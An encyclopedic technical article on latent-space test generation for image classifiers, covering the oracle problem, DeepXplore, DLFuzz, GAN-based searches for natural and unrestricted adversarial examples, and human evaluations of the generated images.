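# Latent-space test generation for neural networks and unrestricted adversarial examples

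## Image classifiers, generated test images and the missing correct answer

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9 or a thousand kinds of object. Latent-space test generation is a family of methods for finding pictures that a classifier mislabels. These methods use a generator, a trained model that turns a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a picture. The set of all possible latent vectors is the latent space. The tester searches this space for vectors whose pictures the classifier gets wrong, rather than collecting photographs or altering existing ones pixel by pixel.

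Two research communities have worked on this since 2017. Machine learning researchers, many of them concerned with attackers, call the images unrestricted adversarial examples. These are images with a clear correct label that the classifier gets wrong, however far they are from any known image. Software engineers call them test inputs, and call a tool that produces them a test input generator. In both fields, a newly generated image has no label, so someone has to supply the correct answer before anyone can tell whether the classifier is wrong.

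### Why a classifier labels anything

To the network a picture is an array of numbers. An image from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 grey values; a typical input for ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each. From this array the network computes one number $f_k(x)$ for each class $k$, and the softmax function turns these numbers into positive scores that add up to one:

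$$\sigma_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_r e^{f_r(x)}}$$

The class with the highest score is the prediction, and people usually call that score the classifier's confidence. The scores have to add up to one and the list of classes usually has no entry for "none of these", so the classifier assigns every image to one of the listed classes. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, compare this with ordinary software, where a square root function can raise an exception when it receives a negative number. A classifier of animal pictures has no such check, so it labels a photograph of a car as an animal.

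*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a very common type of network can be highly confident on inputs unlike any it was trained on. A ReLU network, whose units pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every $f_k$ is a linear function plus a constant. Suppose all the values of an input $x$ are multiplied by a growing factor $\alpha$. Because the regions are finite in number and convex, the point $\alpha x$ eventually enters one region and never leaves it. From then on, the gap between the fastest-growing $f_k$ and the others keeps widening, so the softmax score of its class tends to 1. This holds for almost every starting direction, under a mild condition on the weights.

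Real pixel values have an upper limit, so the theorem does not apply directly to images, but measurements by Hein and colleagues are consistent with it. Their network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, had a mean confidence of 0.949 on its own test pictures and 0.825 on random noise. Their MNIST network's mean confidence on noise was lower, at 0.463, but when the researchers adjusted the noise to raise confidence, both networks reached 1.000. Training the networks to give low confidence on noise, including adjusted noise, reduced the CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence on adjusted noise to 0.112, close to an even split over ten classes. The training did not change its mean confidence on photographs from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with other classes, which stayed at 0.764.

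*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) had already produced such images deliberately, using an evolutionary algorithm that mutates images and keeps the highest-scoring one so far for each class. In fewer than 50 generations, it produced patterns that look nothing like digits but that an MNIST network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence. ImageNet was harder: when the algorithm mutated pixels independently, the median confidence over the 1,000 classes was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, though it reached 88.11% with an encoding that favours regular patterns.

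Newer networks have the same weakness. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) repeated the experiments and added a much simpler search. It starts from a black canvas, changes one colour value of one random pixel, keeps the change if the confidence in the target class rises, and repeats this 50,000 times. On ViT-B/16, a transformer image classifier, the search reached a median confidence of 99.61% with under 4% of the canvas altered. Retraining the network with a separate class for fooling images did not stop the search when it was allowed more tries. Encoders that compare images with descriptions or with other images, instead of choosing from a fixed list, have a similar problem. *SPOOK* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) altered about 0.3% of the values of a white canvas, and the encoder OpenCLIP then ranked the chosen ImageNet class first among 1,000 in 94.1% of cases.

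A high score is therefore not evidence that a picture shows anything, and a tester cannot use the classifier's output to distinguish misclassified valid images from meaningless ones.

### The oracle problem and its first workaround

Software engineers call the lack of a known correct answer the oracle problem. An oracle is whatever distinguishes correct behaviour from incorrect. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveys work going back to 1978, when William Howden introduced the term "test oracle". A formal specification, an earlier version of the program or a crash can serve as an oracle. Barr and colleagues note that when no such oracle is adequate, a person is the final source of the answer.

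Image classifiers are hard to test because there is usually no automatic way to get the correct label for a new image. *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) states the problem formally. Let $o(x)$ be the correct label of image $x$ and $f(x)$ the label that the classifier predicts. A test with image $x$ fails if $f(x) \neq o(x)$. But anyone who could compute $o$ would have had no reason to train $f$, and asking people to label every test image costs too much.

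A definition of the oracle $o$ also has to deal with images such as static, which people cannot label. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) defines the oracle only on the set $\mathcal{O}$ of images that look realistic to people. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines it on all images but adds a "garbage class" for those that people cannot label. Either way, the classifier only has to match the oracle on images to which people would give one of the task's labels.

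The early workaround was to stay close to pictures with known labels. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) states it as a proxy oracle: a new image passes if some correctly labelled image lies close enough to it and the network gives both the same label. If the labels differ, the tester has found an adversarial example of the traditional, perturbation-based kind. Song and colleagues write the set of these as

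$$\mathcal{A}_p = \{x \in \mathcal{O} \;:\; \exists\, x' \in \mathcal{T},\; \|x - x'\| \le \epsilon,\; f(x') = o(x') = o(x) \neq f(x)\}$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ is a set of labelled test images. The classifier labels the starting image $x'$ correctly and the altered image $x$ incorrectly. The two images have the same correct label and are within a distance $\epsilon$ of each other. The bars denote a norm, which measures this distance. Common choices are the largest change to any pixel value ($\ell_\infty$), the Euclidean distance ($\ell_2$) and the number of changed pixels ($\ell_0$).

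A computer can easily check every part of this definition except $o(x') = o(x)$. Researchers mostly did not check that condition, and instead chose a small $\epsilon$ and assumed the label had not changed.

Tramèr and colleagues looked for changes within the usual bounds that make people give an image a different label. On MNIST, they turned a 3 into a 5 by altering 20 pixels. When each pixel could change by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, 21% of their automated attempts led human labellers to choose a different digit. At a limit of 0.4, the success rate was 37% for automated attempts and 88% for changes the researchers made by hand. One classifier provably kept the correct original label for 87% of the test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the handmade images, its labels matched people's 12% of the time, because it still output the original digit after the image had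 become a different one.

Those bounds are generous, and the assumption probably holds for truly invisible changes, but a better distance measure could not make it safe in general. Tramèr and colleagues also prove that a distance measure which always puts images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. Anyone who had such a measure could classify each new image by giving it the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

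### DeepXplore and DLFuzz

The first testing tools for neural networks took over this habit of working near labelled or at least trusted images. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, used several networks trained for the same task as a check on one another. The tool starts from a seed, an existing image $x$ that all the networks put in the same class $c$. It picks one network $j$ at random and changes the pixels, step by step along the gradient, to increase

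$$\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] \;-\; \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] \;+\; \lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

where $F_k(x)[c]$ is the score of network $k$ for class $c$. The first two terms hold the other networks at the old answer while driving network $j$ away from it. In the last term, $f_n(x)$ is the output of a neuron that no test so far has activated. It is there to raise what the paper calls neuron coverage, the share of neurons that the tests activate at least once, by analogy with the share of program lines that a conventional test suite runs. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ balance the goals.

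When networks built for the same task disagree on an input, at least one of them must be wrong, so this error can be detected without a label. Using 2,000 seeds per dataset, Pei and colleagues found thousands of such disagreements across 15 networks and five datasets. In the best-known one, a driving network correctly steered left on one image but steered right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version.

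Disagreement proves an error only if the altered picture still has a correct answer, and it shows that network $j$ is wrong only if that answer is still the seed's. For images, *DeepXplore* therefore allows only a change of lighting, one small rectangle over part of the picture, or several tiny black rectangles that imitate dirt on a lens. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports cases in which the comparison passed an image as correct because all the networks gave it the same wrong label. Many tasks also lack three good networks to compare.

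*DLFuzz* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) dropped the extra networks and compared a single network's predictions before and after a tiny change to the image. Its objective adds up the scores of the few classes ranked just below the original one, subtracts the score of the original class, and adds the outputs of neurons to activate. The tool follows the gradient of this objective and reports an error as soon as the predicted label changes. This method depends entirely on the correct label staying the same, because if the picture has really become something else, the prediction should change. The tool therefore keeps an altered image for further mutation only if its $\ell_2$ distance from the original is below about 0.02.

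Guo and colleagues looked at all 366 adversarial images that their tool produced and found that each still showed the same thing as the original. Although they were checking their own tool, the changes are so faint that there is little reason to doubt the result. They also report perturbations about 90% smaller than those of DeepXplore on the same networks.

Keeping the changes small also limits these methods. They use the distance bound as the oracle, assuming that a small enough change leaves the label correct, so a tester who loosens the bound to reach new kinds of picture loses the reason to trust the label. Riccio and Tonella add that such tools can only modify existing images and may leave large regions of valid inputs untested. For example, a seven handwritten with a crossbar and a slant can be far in pixel distance from every seven in the test set. Song and colleagues point out that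 an attacker who can put stickers on a stop sign can also make a new one, in another size and font, that drivers would recognise at once.

### Generators and their latent spaces

To use images further from the seeds, a tester needs another reason to expect that each image shows what it should. A generator provides one. Only a tiny fraction of all possible pixel arrays look like digits or animals, and a model trained on real images has learned roughly which ones do.

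A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two networks. The encoder compresses an image into the means and variances of a normal distribution with a modest number of dimensions, and the decoder rebuilds the image from a point sampled from that distribution. Training reduces both the difference between the original and rebuilt images and the divergence of the encoder's distribution from a standard normal one. The random sampling makes the latent space smooth, so neighbouring points decode to similar images. A VAE is convenient for testing because the encoder gives a latent vector for any existing, labelled image.

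A basic generative adversarial network (GAN) has no encoder. Its generator turns random latent vectors into images, while a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish these from real images. The two networks are trained against each other. GAN images are often more realistic than those of a VAE, but training is less stable and can end in mode collapse, where the generator reproduces only a small part of the variety in the training data.

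A plain GAN gives no control over what appears in the image. A class-conditional GAN takes a label $y$ as well as the latent vector $z$ and produces an image $g(z, y)$. In one such design, the auxiliary classifier GAN (AC-GAN), a classifier predicts the labels of real and generated images during training, and the generator also learns to produce images that this classifier labels as $y$. Class-conditional GANs are useful for testing because each generated image comes with an expected label, although the image may not actually show the requested class.

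A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that adds noise to an image in many small steps until only noise is left. After training, it can start from pure noise and produce a new image. Stable Diffusion, a widely used diffusion model, starts with a noisy latent vector, refines it step by step guided by a text prompt, such as a description of the wanted class, and decodes the result into an image.

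With any of these models a search can move by small random steps. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, use

$$z_{\text{new}} = z + \delta \cdot \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1)^d$$

that is, they add normally distributed noise to each of the $d$ numbers in the latent vector and scale it with a step size $\delta$. In pixel space such noise would look like grain. After passing through the generator it can instead change the style, pose or colour of the whole object, so a short step in latent space can be a very long one in pixels. That is the attraction, and it also means that the old argument for the label, that hardly anything in the picture has changed, no longer applies.

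### Valid pictures, surviving labels and the margin

Without that argument, the tester has to ask two questions about a generated picture. The first is whether it shows anything from the task at all. Riccio and Tonella call an input valid if a human who knows the domain can confidently give it a label from the task. A valid input need not be realistic; a garishly edited photograph of a dog may look unreal and still be valid for a classifier of animals. The second question is whether the picture still belongs to the class of the seed that the search started from. A valid image is label-preserving if people assign it to that class. If the classifier under test gets such an image wrong, it has made a true misclassification.

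The search itself sees neither property. It typically follows a number such as the one that Maryam and colleagues minimise, the score of the expected class minus the highest score of any other class:

$$m(x) = \sigma_{\text{expected}}(x) - \max_{i \neq \text{expected}} \sigma_i(x)$$

This confidence margin is near 1 when the classifier gives the expected label high confidence, 0 when that label ties with another class, and negative when the prediction has changed.

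Suppose a tester starts from the latent vector of a handwritten 5 and keeps every step that lowers the margin. The scores might develop like this (the numbers are made up for illustration):

| Point on the latent path | Score for 5 | Highest other score (for 6) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Partway | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| End | 0.43 | 0.53 | −0.10 |

At the end, the classifier returns a 6 where the tester expected a 5, and the tool reports a failure. Whether the classifier is wrong depends on the picture, which the table does not show.

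The generated image may be a 5 with an unusually round belly and a short top stroke, which anybody would still read as a 5. In that case, the classifier's answer of 6 is a true misclassification. But the path through latent space may also have closed the lower loop of the 5 and bent its top stroke into the stem of a 6. People now see a 6, so the classifier is right and the expected label is out of date. The strokes may also have blurred into a smudge that nobody would call a digit. The classifier still returns a 6 because it has to return some label, but the image has no correct one.

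The margin is −0.10 in all three cases, so a search guided only by the margin will not favor the first, and a person has to check the images. Riccio and Tonella recruited 220 people to check images from five test input generators, and found that the images did not always have the same label as their seed.

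## First searches through the latent space of a GAN, 2017–2018

The first searches of this kind used GANs but started from different inputs. *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (Zhao, Dua and Singh, 2017) started from an existing image and looked for the nearest generated image with a different prediction. Song and colleagues started from a random latent vector and a chosen class. The starting point determines the reason for trusting the expected label.

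### An inverter and two searches

Zhao and colleagues wanted adversarial examples that might plausibly occur in use. Real handwritten digits don't contain computed noise, so a classifier's failure on a digit with such noise reveals little about how it handles handwriting. They therefore searched for examples on the data manifold, the comparatively thin set of images that real data occupy, and measured distance in latent space.

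Their generator $G$ is a Wasserstein GAN, a variant that is easier to train. A GAN has no encoder, so to search around an existing image they also trained an inverter $I$, a network that maps an image back to a latent vector. Its training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\|G(I(x)) - x\| \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\,[\mathcal{L}(z, I(G(z)))]$$

The first term penalises any difference between a real image and the image regenerated from its inverted latent vector. The second penalises any difference between a random latent vector and the one recovered by inverting the image it generates. For images, $\mathcal{L}$ is the Euclidean distance and $\lambda$ is 1. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, compare this with the cycle consistency loss of CycleGAN, an image translation model, but note that here the generator is fully trained before the inverter's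 training begins.

The adversarial example for an image $x$ is then

$$x^* = G(z^*), \qquad z^* = \arg\min_{\tilde z}\,\|\tilde z - I(x)\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(G(\tilde z)) \neq f(x)$$

This definition compares two predictions of the same classifier and does not use the correct label. The method therefore runs on unlabelled data, but it does not check that $x^*$ still shows the same thing as $x$.

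Zhao and colleagues give two ways to search for $z^*$. The first, iterative stochastic search, works outwards from $I(x)$. Starting at $r = 0$, it draws $N$ random vectors with lengths between $r$ and $r + \Delta r$, adds each to $I(x)$, generates an image from each sum, and classifies the images. If every prediction still equals $f(x)$, it increases $r$ by $\Delta r$ and repeats. If any differ, it returns the image with a different prediction whose latent vector is closest to $I(x)$. With the settings for images, $N = 5{,}000$ and $\Delta r = 0.01$, a search that ends at a distance of 1.6 takes 160 rounds and generates 800,000 images.

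The second, hybrid shrinking search, starts with a wide range of lengths, from $l = 0$ to a preset upper limit $r$, and tightens it:

1. Draw $N$ vectors with lengths between $l$ and $r$. If none changes the prediction, raise $l$ to the midpoint of the range. If some do, keep the closest, make its distance the new $r$, and reset $l$ to 0. Continue until the range is narrower than $\Delta r$.
2. Search the shell of width $\Delta r$ just inside $r$. If it contains a closer example, make that example's distance the new $r$. If not, move the shell inwards by $\Delta r$. Stop after a fixed number of failures in a row, or when $r$ reaches 0.

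The second search gave results similar to the first's, about four times as fast. Both searches need only the predicted label, so they also work on classifiers without gradients, such as random forests. Five thousand random directions cover a 64-dimensional space very thinly, so the distance either search returns is only an upper limit on the smallest distance.

### Digits, churches and sentences

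On MNIST, Zhao and colleagues attacked a random forest of five decision trees (90.45% test accuracy) and LeNet, an early convolutional network (98.71%). The adversarial examples look like digits with altered strokes. For example, dimming the vertical stroke of a 5 made LeNet predict a 3. An altered stroke is easier to interpret than noise because it shows a part of the digit that the prediction depends on.

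Zhao and colleagues' second image task was to distinguish churches from towers in 64 × 64 colour photographs. To change the prediction from church to tower, the search sharpened a roof, narrowed a building or turned a tree into a tower. To change it from tower to church, the search altered a picture of the Eiffel Tower by narrowing the tower and turning a woman into a building. These changes are natural for the domain, as Zhao and colleagues say, but a picture in which a tree has become a tower may really be a picture of a tower, in which case the new prediction is correct. The classifier was also right on only 71.3% of test images, so its mistakes were easy to find among ordinary photographs.

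Text is harder for perturbation methods because a word cannot change by an imperceptible amount. Here an autoencoder turned sentences into continuous codes, and a generator and inverter translated between these codes and latent vectors of 100 numbers. The task was textual entailment, deciding whether a second sentence follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). For the premise "The man walks among the large trees," the sentence "The man is lost in the woods" is neutral. The search against TreeLSTM, the most accurate of three classifiers, changed the second sentence to "The man is lost in a bed." The prediction became contradiction, which most readers would probably consider correct.

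The translation experiment, run on Google Translate in October 2017, handles this problem better. A translation has no class label, so Zhao and colleagues wrote probing functions that each check for a particular fault. One accepts an English sentence if it contains two given verbs and its German translation contains only one of them. Starting from a sentence about people "eating" in a dim restaurant, the search found one about people eating in a living room, whose German translation merged "eating" into a compound noun. Comparing the new sentence with its own translation is enough to show that a verb is missing, even though the new sentence differs in meaning from the original. The approach requires a property of the output that a program can check, which is rarely available in image classification.

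### Latent distance as a score for classifiers

Zhao and colleagues also compared classifiers by the distance $\Delta z = \|z^* - I(x)\|$. They attacked several classifiers from the same 100 digits or 1,260 sentences, and recorded each classifier's average distance and how often its distance was the largest.

| Task | Classifier | Test accuracy | Average $\Delta z$ | Largest $\Delta z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
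| MNIST | Random forest | 90.45% | 1.24 | 22% of inputs |
| MNIST | LeNet | 98.71% | 1.61 | 78% |
| Entailment | Word embeddings | 62.04% | 0.12 | 15% |
| Entailment | LSTM | 69.60% | 0.14 | 18% |
| Entailment | TreeLSTM | 89.04% | 0.26 | 66% |

More accurate classifiers needed larger changes. The same held across 80 MNIST classifiers that differed in layer size, regularisation and amount of training data. Zhao and colleagues concluded that latent distance could help evaluate a classifier without labelled data.

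The correlation is believable, but without labels, a large $\Delta z$ cannot distinguish a good classifier from an insensitive one. A perfect classifier changes its prediction only where the digit really becomes another digit. The search would still return an image for it, at a large distance, and every such image would be a false alarm. A classifier that predicts 3 for every image never changes its prediction, so its distance is infinite although it is useless. Tramèr and colleagues tested a real insensitive classifier, a provably robust network that kept its original prediction after the digit had changed. The 80 classifiers all had ordinary training, which probably keeps them from being this insensitive.

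The search becomes less useful to a tester as classifiers improve, because it has to go further from the original image and more of the images it finds will have changed class. A pilot study by Zhao and colleagues, with 20 digits and 13 responses to each question, is consistent with this. People thought that 88% of the images found against a random forest looked handwritten, but only 71% of those found against LeNet, the more accurate classifier. When asked which of the two images was closer to the original, they chose the random forest's 87% of the time. In another comparison, 78% of responses rated the latent-space changes as more natural than those made by the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the classifier's error.

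Zhao and colleagues did not ask participants which digit they saw. They acknowledge that their method implicitly assumes a small enough change preserves the class, and that in some cases they saw the class change. They correctly reply that pixel perturbations have the same problem when the allowed change is large. However, the tester sets a pixel limit in advance, whereas this search continues until the prediction changes.

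### When the correct label is known by construction

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested latent search on images whose labels no person has to judge. They built a dataset of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, using a program that shifts, shears, scales and rotates each letter, and treated the program's parameters as the latent space. The search could change the transformation but not the letter or the font, so the correct label stayed the same. It still found letters that the classifier got wrong, although this was much harder than finding pixel perturbations. Latent search can therefore find true misclassifications, and the doubt about Zhao and colleagues' images comes from the learned generator and its unlabelled latent space.

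These mistakes became rarer as the classifier trained on more images, and its test error fell with them. Stutz and colleagues conclude that the mistakes are ordinary generalisation errors, in which the classifier fails on images from the distribution it was supposed to learn. Pixel perturbations, by contrast, left the manifold almost at right angles, and for a given way of training, more data hardly affected how often they succeeded.

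Stutz and colleagues then replaced the program with learned generators, each combining a VAE and a GAN. When they trained a separate generator for each class and added the misclassified images to the classifier's training data, test accuracy improved on both the font letters and EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. When they trained one generator on all classes, as Zhao and colleagues had done, the search crossed into neighbouring classes, even after they cut the permitted change to each latent number from 0.3 to 0.1. Training on those images produced a slightly worse classifier than ordinary training, as one would expect from wrong labels.

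*The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) also avoids needing the label, by searching for two latent vectors at once. It looks for a pair $z, z'$ whose images are nearly identical but whose predictions differ as much as possible. If the two images have the same correct label, at least one prediction is wrong, whatever that label is. DeepXplore relies on the same argument but compares several networks instead of two images. In both methods, the images may show nothing at all and so have no correct label. Jalal and colleagues acknowledge that neither image is guaranteed to be real or close to a real one. To attack Defense-GAN, which replaces each input with a similar generated image before classifying it, they went back to using test images with known labels and required the generated image to stay near them. This attack reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy to 3%, whereas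 an earlier attack had reduced it to 55%.

### Unrestricted adversarial examples

Song and colleagues kept the single search but had the generator produce a chosen class. They define an unrestricted adversarial example as any member of

$$\mathcal{A}_u = \{x \in \mathcal{O} \;:\; o(x) \neq f(x)\}$$

where $\mathcal{O}$ and $o$ are again the set of realistic-looking images and the oracle. Every perturbation-based example belongs to this set. The definition of $\mathcal{A}_p$ already requires $x \in \mathcal{O}$ and $o(x) \neq f(x)$, and then adds that a correctly classified test image with the same label must lie within distance $\epsilon$. Dropping that last requirement can only enlarge the set.

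Unrestricted adversarial examples also include ordinary test errors, so every imperfect classifier has them. An attacker or a tester needs a way to produce them on demand, including against networks built to resist attack. Other researchers adopted the same name for a contest they launched in 2018.

One reviewer for NeurIPS (2018), the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, thought the idea unoriginal because GANs had already been used in attacks. The published review cited GANs that produce adversarial perturbations and others that produce internet domain names. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) still distinguishes attacks in which the generator produces a perturbation to add to an image from those in which it produces the adversarial image itself. Only the second kind can work without a starting image, but the tester then has no existing label to reuse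 for the generated image.

Song and colleagues take the label from the generator. They use an AC-GAN. If it were ideal, its image $g(z, y)$ would always show class $y$, and any pair with $f(g(z, y)) \neq y$ would be an unrestricted adversarial example. To find such pairs, the attacker chooses a source class $y_s$, which people should see, and a target class $y_t$, which the classifier should return. The attacker then draws a random latent vector $z^0$ and, starting from it, changes $z$ to minimise $\mathcal{L}_0 + \lambda_1\mathcal{L}_1 + \lambda_2\mathcal{L}_2$, where

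$$\mathcal{L}_0 = -\log f(y_t \mid g(z, y_s))$$

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\{|z_i - z_i^0| - \epsilon,\; 0\}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_2 = -\log c(y_s \mid g(z, y_s))$$

Here $f(y \mid x)$ is the score that the classifier under test gives to class $y$, and $m$ is the length of the latent vector.

Minimising $\mathcal{L}_0$ raises the score of the wrong class. $\mathcal{L}_1$ penalises each latent number only for moving more than $\epsilon$ from its starting value. Because every search starts at its own random point, this keeps the results varied; without it, all searches for a class might end at the same image. $\mathcal{L}_2$ favours images that the AC-GAN's auxiliary classifier, $c$, still assigns to the source class. Here $c$ automatically substitutes for a human judge, on the hypothesis that $c$ and $f$ make largely unrelated mistakes.

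In the paper's settings, $\lambda_2$ was 0 in every MNIST run and 100 for the other two datasets. The automatic judge was therefore switched off on MNIST, and only the generator's training to produce the requested class and the pull towards $z^0$ kept each image a picture of the intended digit.

The search follows gradients through both networks, so it needs access to the classifier's internals, unlike the searches of Zhao and colleagues. It runs for 100 to 500 steps and restarts from a new $z^0$ if the prediction has not changed by then. An untargeted version accepts any wrong class. Another version adds a small optimised change to the pixels after generation. This last version becomes very similar to a standard perturbation attack if one replaces the generator with a list of test images and holds the latent vector fixed.

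### What people saw in the images

Song and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, on SVHN (photographed house numbers) and on CelebA (celebrity faces, which the classifiers sorted into female and male). They chose these tasks because people can easily label the images. They trained the GANs on all the images in each dataset, including the test images, but trained the classifiers only on the training images, so the attack drew on more data than the classifiers did.

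Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, labelled each generated image. They could answer "N/A" if the image was not legitimate or fitted no class. The majority vote counted as the correct label. As a check, workers labelled ordinary MNIST digits the same way, and 99.6% of the majority votes were right.

Every image in the evaluation fooled the classifier, because the search continues until it finds one that does. The success rate is the share of these images that people assigned to the source class. It excludes abandoned searches, so it indicates how far a reported failure can be trusted but not how hard failures are to find.

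Song and colleagues first attacked two MNIST networks with certified defences, one by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang and one by Kolter and Wong. A certified defence comes with a proof that, for many images, no change below a set limit can alter the prediction. If each pixel can change by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the proofs imply that perturbations can succeed on at most 35% of digits for the first network and 5.8% for the second. With 1,000 generated images per digit, Song and colleagues had success rates of 86.6% and 88.8%.

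The digit 1 was a large exception to these averages, with rates of 48.3% and 57.3%, while every other digit was above 80%. A 1 is a single stroke, so there may be few ways to alter it enough to change the prediction while people still see a 1.

Song and colleagues then attacked adversarially trained networks, which had learned from perturbation-based adversarial examples as well as ordinary images. This time they made 100 images for each pair of source and target classes.

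| Dataset | Success rate | With added pixel changes | Perturbation attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 85.2% | 85.0% | 10.4% |
| SVHN | 84.2% | 91.6% | 59.9% |
| CelebA | 91.1% | 86.7% | 20.5% |

Song and colleagues warn against comparing the new attack directly with the perturbation attacks, because the latter were untargeted and had to stay within a small distance of the original image. The denominators also differ, because the last column gives the share of attempts that fooled the network, while the other two give the share of images that people accepted among those that had already fooled it. The eightfold gap on MNIST therefore doesn't show that the new attack is eight times as strong.

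All five workers agreed on roughly half of the images in each dataset, and a three-to-two vote counted as much as a unanimous one. Some of the accepted images would be doubtful by Riccio and Tonella's standard of a confident label.

### Could people spot the generated images?

A perturbation attack can also defeat a certified network if the allowed change is large enough. Song and colleagues raised the limit to 0.31 for the first network and 0.2 for the second, which gave success rates of 86.0% and 83.5%, similar to those of their own attack. They then showed people an adversarial image beside a real one and asked which was synthetic, a test in which guessing would be right half the time.

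For the first network, people identified the perturbed image in 92.9% of pairs and the generated image in 76.8%. For the second, the figures were 87.6% and 78.2%. The generated images were harder to spot, but people still usually recognised them. This does not make the success rates less valid, because an image can look synthetic and still have an obvious label.

The comparison may also make the generator look better than it is. One NeurIPS reviewer observed that the heavily perturbed digits still looked handwritten and that the main change was a fuzzy background, which is easy to notice because MNIST's backgrounds are plain black. The reviewer thought the generated digits looked distorted too, and suggested repeating the test on richer images such as CIFAR-10's, where the background would make the perturbation harder to see.

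### Other classifiers on the same images

Song and colleagues then tested other classifiers on the MNIST images that had fooled the adversarially trained network and whose labels people had confirmed. Two networks with ordinary training classified 95.1% and 92.7% of them correctly, compared with over 99% of ordinary digits. A second adversarially trained network classified 93.7% correctly. The two certified networks did worse, with accuracy falling from 95.8% to 77.1% and from 98.2% to 84.3%.

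These numbers are usually a measure of danger, since an attacker without access to a classifier can try images made for another one. But networks not used in the search mostly gave the same answer as the human voters. This is reassuring for a tester, because it suggests that most of these images do show the intended digit. It also means that most of the failures were specific to the network under attack.

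With added pixel changes of up to 0.3, the images transferred better, and the accuracy of Kolter and Wong's network fell to 63.0%. A change of 0.3 is three times the limit that network was certified for, and the two ordinary networks had no protection against perturbations, so part of this drop is probably due to the pixel changes rather than the generated shapes.

### Why the certificates still hold

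A certificate for a particular digit $x$ guarantees that $f(x') = f(x)$ for every image $x'$ that differs from $x$ by at most 0.1 in each pixel. A counterexample would have to be an $x'$ inside that region with a different prediction. The generated images are new digits, with strokes in other places, and Song and colleagues did not require them to lie near any certified digit. A certificate computed around a misclassified generated image would only guarantee that the wrong prediction stays the same under small changes.

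Song and colleagues say that the original defences are not broken, because they address a different threat. A NeurIPS reviewer found the comparison "somewhat misleading" and asked them to state more explicitly that it was not a fair evaluation of those defences. The criticism is reasonable, because the table puts 88.8% beside 5.8%. But the result matters to someone who relies on such a network, because the proof covers small regions around known digits and people write digits outside those regions.

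### Is the classifier or the generator wrong?

When $f(g(z, y)) \neq y$, either the classifier has made a mistake or the generator has failed to draw class $y$. In an appendix, Song and colleagues argue that the classifier is the more likely culprit. They begin with a random matrix with $m$ inputs and $n$ outputs, whose entries are independent and at most $K$ in size. If each input changes by at most $\epsilon$, then with probability $1 - \delta$ the average change per output is at most

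$$\epsilon K m \;+\; 4\,\epsilon K m\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\log 2 + \frac{\log(1/\delta)}{m}\right)}$$

This limit is low when there are few inputs and many outputs, as in a generator, which turns a short latent vector into hundreds or thousands of pixels. A classifier does the reverse, turning many pixels into a few scores. Song and colleagues treat both networks as approximately linear around each input and assume that the resulting matrices also have independent, bounded entries. They infer that a small step in latent space should change the generator's image less than small changes in an image change the classifier's scores. If the generator and classifier then disagree, the classifier is probably wrong.

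They describe these assumptions as strong and say that they have not proved the extension to real networks. The proposition itself also has problems. Each output is a sum of $m$ terms, and none of them can change by more than $\epsilon K$, so the output cannot change by more than $\epsilon K m$. This is the first term of the limit, and it holds with certainty for any matrix with entries of at most $K$, so the second term, the probability and the assumption of independence add nothing. The proposition therefore shows only that a network with fewer inputs has a smaller limit if $K is the same for both networks, and there is no reason why it should be. A smaller limit also does not imply a smaller actual change.

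Even a small actual change would not show that the label stayed the same, because a generator can be very stable in average change per pixel and still draw a different digit. Tramèr and colleagues turned a 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 of its 784 pixels. Even if each of those had gone from black to white, the average change would have been under 0.03.

The argument also depends on the latent vector being typical, but the search selected it because the generator and the classifier disagree there. A search that minimises the loss will use the generator's rare failures as readily as the classifier's, and which kind it finds more often depends partly on how common each is.

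The human votes are much better evidence. They support the conclusion on average, since people agreed with the generator on 86.6% and 88.8% of the images made against the certified networks. They also show that the appendix's argument cannot be the explanation. That argument depends only on the sizes of the networks' inputs and outputs, which are the same for every digit, but acceptance varied by digit. Against the first certified network, people accepted 96.8% of the images meant to be an 8 and 48.3% of those meant to be a 1.

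## The 2018 contest on unrestricted attacks and the defences tried since

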